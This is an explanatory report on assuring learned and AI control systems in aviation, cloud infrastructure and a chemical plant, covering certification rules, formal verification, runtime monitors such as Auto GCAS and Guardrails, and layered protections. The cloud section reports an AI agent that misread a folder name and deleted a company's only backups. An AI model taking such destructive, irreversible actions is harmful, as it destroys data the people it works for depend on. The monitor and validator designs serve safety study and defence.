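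The 2024 concept paper also calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the test data. Testing can partly establish this limit. If the networks gave acceptable advice in a million random encounters, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of bad advice below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, but only for encounters like those in the test. Encounters in which two fast aircraft meet almost head-on may be very rare in a random sample and still account for much of the collision risk.

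**Robustness** means that small errors in the inputs should not cause large errors in the output. This is hard to specify because a small change in input can sometimes justify a different output. If another aircraft is directly ahead, a left turn and a right turn may be equally good, and a tiny change in its measured position can reasonably change the advice from one to the other. But the network must not keep switching between them as the aircraft close in. An applicant therefore has to define where a change of advice is acceptable before it can test for unacceptable changes.

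Explainability means giving developers and investigators enough information to find out why a model produced a given output, and giving users enough to act on that output in time. A pilot has seconds to respond to a collision warning, so a plot of the other aircraft's position probably helps more than an explanation of the network's calculations. EASA expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic.

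EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing would have struggled to answer that question for the MAX, because its simulator tests left out the false alarms. EASA's guidance also covers the possible loss of skill among users, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

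Once a system is in service, operators must define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. If drones using ACAS Xu began to fly in dense city traffic, where encounters are closer and slower than in most of the test data, the logged inputs would show the shift, perhaps before an accident happened.

### What mathematicians could prove about the networks

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, whereas tests sample individual inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied formal verification to the ACAS Xu networks.

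Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If someone knew which neurons were passing on zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could check it over an entire region at once. But each network has 300 neurons, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. The Reluplex program avoided most of these by deciding whether a neuron passed on zero only when the proof depended on it.

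The researchers checked ten properties. For one of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, the advice is always a strong right turn. The proof allowed the other aircraft's heading to vary by only about 0.3 degrees. Another property required a network to repeat its advice or report no conflict when the two aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn. The program found an input for which the network did neither. The program ran out of time checking that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and later tools found a counterexample.

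These proofs are much stronger than test results for the regions they cover, and they would be excellent evidence in an application. They are weaker evidence that the system prevents collisions, because each of the ten properties concerns a single answer to a single set of inputs, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice over perhaps a minute, the aircraft's response and the accuracy of its sensors. Someone also has to identify the right properties. The proofs apply to the network as the researchers modelled it, so a version that rounds its numbers differently on board needs a separate argument.

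Verification tools have improved since 2017 and now settle in minutes some questions that originally took more than a day of computing. By 2025 the leading tools, such as α,β-CROWN, could handle image-recognition networks with millions of weights, several hundred times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But they usually prove only modest statements about such networks, for example that no slight change to the pixels of one photograph alters its label. Proving that a camera system recognises every runway in every kind of weather would first require a mathematical definition of what a runway looks like, which nobody has. Large language models, with billions of weights, are far too large for these tools to verify.

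According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the industry is still exploring formal methods as a way to meet EASA's objectives. Another candidate is a simple monitor that overrides the network in flight, which requires no proof about the network itself.

### After the consultation

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 opened on 10 November 2025 and ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal is deliberately general. A second proposal is supposed to write the first one's requirements into the separate rules for aircraft design, flight operations, air traffic control and other fields. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 sets of rules to amend.

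EASA planned to consult on the second proposal in 2026, but the consultation had apparently not opened by early September. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators on its recent AI work listed only one formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), published on 10 September, still described the agency as moving toward requirements for each field. EASA plans to issue its opinion on the second proposal in 2027, the step before the European Commission can change the law. Aerodromes and some other fields come later.

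EASA (2026) published a third concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Like its predecessors, it is guidance, so it does not replace the missing proposal.

EASA can already set special conditions for an individual project based on the concept papers, so an applicant does not have to wait for the proposed rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

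### How the FAA goes about it

The FAA started by asking companies to bring it real projects, rather than by writing a general framework. It settles the new questions case by case, in documents called issue papers, and plans to draw up broader standards from what it learns.

Its main example so far resembles ACAS Xu on a small scale. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a compact neural network to replace a computationally demanding calculation in a function that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose this function because the risk was low. It only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and it is rated level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The network still had to meet all the usual assurance requirements.

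Both agencies begin with less critical functions and want models that stay fixed after approval, but they differ on what counts as the best evidence. The FAA worries that ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard in preparation, focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA would prefer that applicants set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

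The FAA's approach looks attractive for the ACAS Xu networks because anyone can compare the finished networks with the tables, and Reluplex found faults in them without any information about how they were trained. But most learned functions have no reference table. A network that recognises runways can be judged only against examples, so it matters a lot how those examples were collected and labelled. EASA's emphasis on process makes more sense for such networks.

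The joint standard was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. The working group, which includes both regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

### Objections and EASA's replies

Manufacturers worry most about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if EASA and the FAA fail to agree, companies will have to certify their systems twice, which would probably cost enough to keep machine learning off aircraft altogether. They work for companies that would pay for this, but the concern is plausible, since a function like the cruise-altitude adviser saves too little to justify much paperwork. EASA's response is to make the effort proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. The FAA was also in the group that helped draft NPA 2025-07, with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Ryan's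 *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of their certification work in June 2026. These steps do not yet commit the agencies to accepting each other's approvals of AI.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA tells developers what to achieve but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving it. EASA has funded research on this and plans to issue guidance on acceptable methods alongside the new rules. Until then, an applicant can't be sure that its evidence will be enough.

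EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit systems in certified environments to keep learning in flight. Developers can retrain a model on the ground with data from service, then introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. This means a system that could adapt to a new hazard overnight has to wait for its next approved update. But the restriction is hard to argue with, because if the ACAS Xu networks changed their weights after every encounter, a proof about one version would not apply to the next. The restriction does not rule out reinforcement learning, since a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it like any other.

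The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks EASA's proposal may be too permissive. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. This position would rule out most of Level 2 and all of Level 3. EASA replies that stricter safeguards apply to the most critical uses, and that it has initially limited how critical an AI system may be.

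The association also points out that an AI system at the edge of its operating domain may produce a made-up answer without any warning to the user. This is a familiar problem with large language models, which also fit EASA's framework badly in other ways. Their input can be any text, so it is hard to define the limits of the operating domain or show that the training data represent it. An avionics company that builds on another firm's model may also be unable to trace that model's training data.

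EASA's 2024 concept paper left language models for later editions, and in September 2026 EASA still listed them among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss with the industry. They may be easier to approve as tools used on the ground. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which could cover a language model that drafts test cases for an engineer to check. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

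## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a simple monitor that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives it back. This reverses the arrangement on the 737 MAX, where pilots were the backup for a machine. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but the same design could monitor and override a neural network without anyone having to prove how the network behaves, which is the hardest part of getting learned software approved.

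### Taking over from an unconscious pilot

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pilots pass out in a hard turn because blood drains from the brain. Others lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long.

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's GPS position, its altitude and a digital terrain map. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the program predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the map and, if a crash is likely, prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, the program rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The manoeuvre is always the same, so pilots know what to expect. They can also override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

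In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover when the F-16 was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, while automatic warnings sounded in the cockpit. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro writes that the student had been less than four seconds from death. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student, a trainee from an allied country, later met the team that had tested the system.

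### Why it waits so long

The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm. Auto GCAS must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last among the requirements, although it is the system's purpose, because an automatic pull-up at the wrong moment could itself cause a crash. MCAS would have failed the first requirement because it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.

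Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that kept a comfortable distance would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS must avoid such interruptions, so it acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). By then, the pilot's failure to pull up is good evidence that something is wrong. The system's first rescue came during a steep strafing attack, split seconds before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

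Waiting to intervene leaves little room for error in the map, the measured position or the predicted path. But frequent interventions would also make flying less safe, because pilots would stop using the system. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single mistake.

### Tests and rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had a working version in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Mapes added them and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. This finding revived the programme.

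Shapiro reports that the tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a similar record of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 recoveries. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,670 recoveries without a failure put the failure probability below about one in 560 with 95% confidence, which would support a claim of SIL 2 on the industrial scale. The testers chose the conditions, so the figure holds only for recoveries like theirs. It also does not cover unwanted activations, which have to be counted over hours of ordinary flying. Even if none had occurred in the 141 hours, their rate could, by the same rule, have been as high as one in 47 hours.

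Published counts of rescues differ, apparently because they date from different years:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020.
- The undated Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.
- Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

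Hobbs and Li of AFRL used the same figures as Lockheed Martin in 2023. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm still cited at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Every count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet carried two pilots.

Counting a rescue requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. The instructor in the 2016 case did not know at first whether the student had woken up in time or Auto GCAS had acted, and a recording of the cockpit display settled the question. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but confirming this would require counting the crashes it failed to prevent as well as the rescues.

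The system is still spreading. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two more jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS…*.

### The general design

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, which has three parts. A primary controller, which may be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network, operates the system. A monitor watches the system and the primary controller's commands. When necessary, a backup controller takes over with a simple action that engineers have verified in advance. An early form is the Simplex architecture, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes as pairing an advanced controller with a simpler one that can take over if it detects unsafe behaviour.

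Because the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, engineers can retrain or replace a neural network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. The more often it heads for a dangerous limit, the more often a failure of the monitor or backup will let the aircraft cross that limit. Suppose a network heads for the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in 1,000 demands. If these failures are independent, the aircraft crosses the limit about once in a million hours. If the network headed for the limit every hour, the aircraft would cross it about once in 1,000 hours with the same monitor and backup.

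### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the system breaks a rule intervenes too late. Engineers therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the system is breaking no rule. The safe set, a smaller set inside it, contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system within the rules from then on.

Hobbs and colleagues use a car approaching a wall to explain the difference between the constraint set and the safe set. The car is in the constraint set as long as it has not hit the wall, even if it is two feet away and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It is in the safe set only if it can still stop before hitting the wall.

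Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and they take 0.2 seconds to respond. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The monitor must act by the time the car is 44 metres from the wall. At 43 metres nothing has gone wrong yet, but the car will hit the wall at about 3 m/s however well it brakes. The distance also depends strongly on speed. At 10 m/s, the car needs only 12 metres.

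An aircraft has many more variables, such as roll, pitch, heading, altitude and position, so calculating its full safe set in advance is impractical. Instead, an onboard computer can repeatedly simulate what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and ends in a condition it can hold, such as steady level flight, the real aircraft is in the safe set. The remaining margin is the smallest gap between the simulated path and any limit. For the car at 20 m/s, the margin is its distance from the wall minus 44 metres.

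### Guardrails: sharing control instead of seizing it

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until it takes over completely. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Guardrails that does this gradually. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

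The weight λ depends on the margin *h*:

λ = e^(−β × max(0, *h*))

When the aircraft is far from any limit, *h* is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, reaching 1 at zero margin, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit this transition happens.

In the car example, suppose β is 0.1 per metre, the driver wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the backup commands braking at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the blended command would be as follows.

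| Distance to wall | Margin | λ | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 m | 60 m | 0.00 | +2.0 m/s² |
| 74 m | 30 m | 0.05 | +1.7 m/s² |
| 54 m | 10 m | 0.37 | −0.6 m/s² |
| 44 m | 0 m | 1.00 | −5.0 m/s² |

The driver would first notice weaker acceleration, then gentle braking, well before an emergency stop was necessary. If the driver turned away from the wall, they would get control back as the margin grew.

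Singletary and colleagues tried Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the aircraft made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California and completed all 14 planned test points. The pilot tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level U-turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned back from a limit, λ fell quickly. While the pilot kept pushing against a limit, λ repeatedly rose and fell, which made the aircraft bob gently up and down. Giving the backup more weight near the limit would have reduced this motion, but the researchers wanted to leave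 the pilot more authority. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary as the aircraft descended toward the floor.

Other tests added a geofence, an invisible vertical wall. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew alongside the geofence, and kept it there while the pilot tried to roll towards the geofence. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach the geofence, the floor and the g limits for 10 minutes.

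The aircraft was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g but went outside that range by fractions of a g. For these limits, Guardrails cut off any command outside the range instead of using blending. This would have been enough if the aircraft had responded with a simple lag, as the model predicted, but its real response was more complicated and overshot the command. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or modelling the response in more detail. They report a 100% success rate, which is fair for the altitude and geofence limits but generous for the g limits.

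All fourteen tests succeeded, but they were staged with one aircraft, and the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a danger that no limit covered. The model left out changes in airspeed because Guardrails did not control airspeed. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent such rapid losses of speed.

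Guardrails supervised a human pilot in every test, although the X-62 can also fly under AI control. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that AI had guided the aircraft into intercept positions against another jet. The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA are testing other F-16s equipped for AI, with a human supervising, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). The mathematical argument for Guardrails does not depend on who issues the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But an AI system could change its commands much faster than a human can, which might provoke responses that the simplified model leaves out, and no Guardrails flight has tested this yet.

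### What the method needs

The monitor needs an accurate measurement of the system's state. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s but its speedometer reads 19, the monitor will calculate that it can wait until 39.9 metres, and the car will hit the wall at about 6 m/s. Sharing a sensor between the primary controller and the monitor is worse, because one false reading can cause the controller to act wrongly and prevent the monitor from detecting the error. Similarly, a single sensor fault on the 737 MAX both triggered MCAS and distracted the crew.

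AFRL faced the measurement problem when it extended Auto GCAS to collisions between aircraft. A stored map is enough for terrain because terrain does not move, but another jet has to report its position, speed and altitude continuously. AFRL successfully demonstrated the software in flight in 2017 but could not put it into service because there was no data link that was both fast and encrypted.

The monitor also needs a good model of how the system will respond. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 54 metres to stop. If the monitor still brakes at 44 metres, the car will hit the wall at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when reality differs from it significantly. One remedy is to plan for the worst plausible case, but a monitor always set for a wet road will brake 10 metres too early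 on a dry one, causing the kind of interference that the designers of Auto GCAS tried hard to avoid.

Finally, the system needs a backup manoeuvre that is known to be safe. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must end in flight it can sustain. Guardrails' model assumes, for example, that the aircraft is upright when the U-turn begins and that there is no wind. The proof does not cover turns that start outside those conditions.

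### Telecom networks and cloud infrastructure

In 2026 Belter and Głąbowski proposed similar protection for telecom networks, where AI may soon run many control loops at once. One controller might increase connection speeds while another shuts down equipment to save energy. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but together they can degrade the service. A decision may also become unsafe after the monitor has approved it, because another controller has since changed the network.

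An F-16 has one pilot and one flight path, so Auto GCAS never has to resolve conflicts between several controllers. For networks where such conflicts can occur, Belter and Głąbowski propose that each decision carry a record of the assumptions it depends on. A runtime layer would watch for changes that break those assumptions and would resolve conflicts between controllers. They also warn against relying on a digital twin, a virtual copy kept up to date with the real network, because someone still has to decide whether the effects it predicts are acceptable. They present an initial architecture and a formal model but have not yet tested the proposal experimentally.

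Telecom networks produce many useful measurements, such as delay and load, but in cloud infrastructure, the rented computers and storage on which many firms run their software, an AI agent can do serious damage while every measurement looks normal. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups called "active", takes the word to mean backups that are still being compiled, and deletes them. The company had no other copies from which to restore its database. The agent had permission to delete files, and the command was valid.

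The agent misunderstood the word "active", and runtime assurance has no obvious way to measure how close an agent is to such a mistake, so there is no margin to calculate. Blending does not help either, because deleting half of the backups is not a safe compromise. The monitor can refuse the command, which is usually a good backup action for a deletion. But refusing can also be unsafe, because a database that runs out of disk space may stop working.

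He and Yu propose a panel of AI validators that can read the system but not change it. The agent submits its planned change together with the evidence for it. The validators are built on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They vote on the change, and some can veto it. A separate gate carries out the change only if enough validators approve. They tested this on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure. A single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. Voting typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds.

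That is a large improvement, but the safety results excluded the ambiguous scenarios, and the ambiguity of the word "active" caused the damage. The panel also lacks the main advantage of Auto GCAS, which is that its monitor is much simpler than the pilot it supervises. A validator that has to judge what an agent meant is about as complex as the agent. He and Yu acknowledge that validators make correlated errors when they share models, prompts or training data, and they do not claim to prove that an approved change is safe.

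Similar errors can occur in physical systems that use large AI models to interpret their surroundings. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that software can lose information when it turns sensor data into objects, and again when it turns decisions about those objects into movement. If a car's vision model does not recognise the wall, the monitor has no distance to compare with 44 metres. Zheng and colleagues would still put a Simplex-style layer around such models, but they look for guarantees only where someone can formally specify correct behaviour.

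Parts of the cloud problem can meet that condition. A short program can check the rule "keep at least two restore points less than a week old" by counting files and reading their dates, whereas "do not delete anything important" requires judgement. The restore-point rule would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent thought "active" meant. An operator has to write such a rule in advance for each kind of loss and can easily miss one, as the Guardrails researchers found when their aircraft lost speed.

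## A chemical plant run partly by reinforcement learning

Since 2022 an AI system trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column's limits are pressures, temperatures and liquid levels that instruments already measure, so the plant can enforce them with equipment that works the same way whether a person or an AI sets the valves. A rule such as "do not delete anything important" is harder to enforce this way because it is hard to turn into numbers.

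ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, runs the plant. The business belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial control systems, supplied the AI.

### Why ENEOS chose this column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It heats a mixture and separates the substances by their boiling points, which are close together. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or the quality of the butadiene suffers. To save steam, the column should also use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can cool the equipment suddenly and upset the balance.

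Conventional automation already ran much of the process. PID controllers, the industry standard, adjust a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model to predict the process and sets the targets for the PID controllers. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that neither method could adequately control these two valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. They therefore made adjustments about 35,000 times a year, with some chance of a mistake each time.

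Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it worked well. The company looked for a task that still needed frequent human action, had a clear goal and useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use. This choice also made the project safer because people had done the job by hand for years, so the plant already had a way to run the column without the AI and protective equipment that had to handle valves in the wrong position.

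### From the simulator to the valves

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, called the reward, and gradually favours actions that score well. A reward for this column could give points for a steady level and for using waste heat, and deduct many points for impure butadiene. If the reward depended only on saving steam, the program would learn to give the column too little heat and ruin the product. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm with Yokogawa in 2018. In an announcement by Yokogawa (2023), the institute's Takamitsu Matsubara called the design of the reward the key to the method.

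The engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the AI there, so that it would not make mistakes on the live column while learning. They then checked the trained model against past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). With live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

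Old records are a limited test of a controller because they show how the column responded to the operators' settings, not how it would have responded to the AI's. For the next six months, the AI therefore recommended valve settings for the real process. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the settings into the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant.

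This exposed the AI to real weather and real raw materials while a person could still stop a bad setting. But any setting the operators rejected never reached the column, so the good results of those months partly reflect the operators' judgement. Only direct control could show how the AI would handle the effects of its own earlier moves.

### Four years of direct control

On 17 January 2022 the companies connected the AI to the valves. It controlled them for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

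Those calls point to a weakness in human supervision. An operator who sees the AI do something unfamiliar can't easily tell a clever adjustment from a fault, and asking a manager takes time. The power to switch off the AI is most useful if the person on duty can use it without asking permission.

The first test took place entirely in winter. After a maintenance shutdown, the companies continued testing for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the raw material changed daily. They reported stable operation and a cut of about 40% in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. That cut is relative to the steam used when operators maintained the liquid level by hand, not to the whole plant's steam use. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. In 2026 Sakura said the system had run for more than four years without any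 problem caused by the model.

All of these results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies' accounts also leave some doubt about how long any one version of the AI has been running. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. But it later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. If nobody has replaced that version since, it has still run for about four years. The plant's staff were building another version, which they hoped would keep the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%.

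A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal there. This process uses a liquid containing amines to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, from natural gas. The engineers again trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator before connecting them to the plant's control system. Once connected, the agents relied on the existing safety functions. The engineers extended the AI's control in three phases until it covered the core of the process.

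In early results at Fadhili, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often. Yokogawa was still evaluating the system when it published these figures. They support the claim that the method works on more than one kind of process, but they do not measure how often the agents make dangerous errors.

### The layers around the AI

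At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit what the AI can do. If the rules allow a valve to be between 20% and 60% open and the AI calls for 90%, the valve stops at 60%. Such limits on single commands catch extreme values, but they can't catch every harmful setting within the normal range. For example, 50% may be wrong on a day when the column needs little heat.

If such a setting drives a measurement too high, an alarm sounds and an operator can turn off the AI. "We can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation," a member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa. Operators would then adjust these two valves by hand again. They may be slower at it after several years without doing so routinely, although staff also say they have learned new techniques from watching the AI.

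If the operator does not solve the problem, an interlock can shut down the equipment. NTNU (2024), Norway's university of science and technology, describes the usual interlock as a combination of instruments that take a measurement such as the pressure in a vessel, a programmable safety controller that checks whether it is too high, and a shutdown valve. Pressure equipment also commonly has a relief valve. In the simplest kind, which needs no software or electricity, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside overcomes it.

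Engineers estimate the combined effect of such barriers with a layer of protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from ENEOS. Suppose a control failure overheats a column once in ten years. The alarm, or the operator's response to it, fails in one case in 10, in line with HSE's figure for operators. The interlock and the relief valve each fail in one case in 100. The accident rate is then

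0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or one accident in a million years. That may seem excessive for one column, but a site with 100 such scenarios would still have an accident about once in 10,000 years.

The result changes when these systems share parts. Suppose the AI and the alarm both read the same pressure sensor, and half of the control failures happen because that sensor reads too low. In those cases, the AI adds heat because the pressure looks low, and the alarm stays silent for the same reason. If the interlock also reads that sensor, only the relief valve is left.

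| Which layers share the AI's sensor | Accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years |
| Alarm | (0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000055 | 180,000 years |
| Alarm and interlock | 0.05 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005 | 2,000 years |

Sharing the sensor with the alarm makes an accident five to six times as likely. Sharing it with the interlock as well makes one 500 times as likely, although the plant has the same number of layers and none of them has become less reliable by itself.

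Layers can share computers as well as sensors. Yokogawa connected the AI to its control system, CENTUM VP, which also has interlock functions and can work with separate emergency shutdown systems. An interlock that runs on the same computers as the AI deserves less credit than one with its own sensor, controller and valve. The calculation also leaves out attackers, who may disable the interlock on purpose.

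### Why the AI gets no credit as a barrier

In the calculation, the AI counts only as a possible cause of trouble. Four trouble-free years, or about 35,000 hours, do not justify giving it a larger role, because by the 3/*n* rule they give 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.75 times a year. The original 35-day test could rule out only rates above one failure in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days.

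It would take 30 trouble-free years to support even the once-in-ten-years figure in the example. The other layers make this uncertainty tolerable. If the AI failed 0.75 times a year and all the layers were independent, an accident would happen about once in 130,000 years.

To count the AI as another protection that would notice and correct rising pressure in 99 cases out of 100, an engineer would need about 300 real or realistically staged emergencies in which it never failed. The extra factor of 0.01 would turn a million years into 100 million on paper. But that factor would make no sense for accidents the AI itself had caused, because whatever misled the AI would probably still be misleading it.

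IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, sets similarly cautious limits for conventional control systems. Unless a control system meets the standard's requirements for safety systems, operators may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). When such a system acts as a protection, they may not claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of 10. Operators can hardly claim more for an AI that runs through the control system, even if it is well tested.

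At Yokkaichi, Sakura stated the principle that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The calculation supports the stricter principle that the other barriers should be sufficient even if the AI contributes nothing.

### What the standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, contains little about AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard's software part, published in 2010, as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This is not a ban, because a developer can still use AI after justifying it to the assessor. But an interlock that has to fail less than once in 100 demands needs SIL 2, so its designers have a strong reason to leave AI out.

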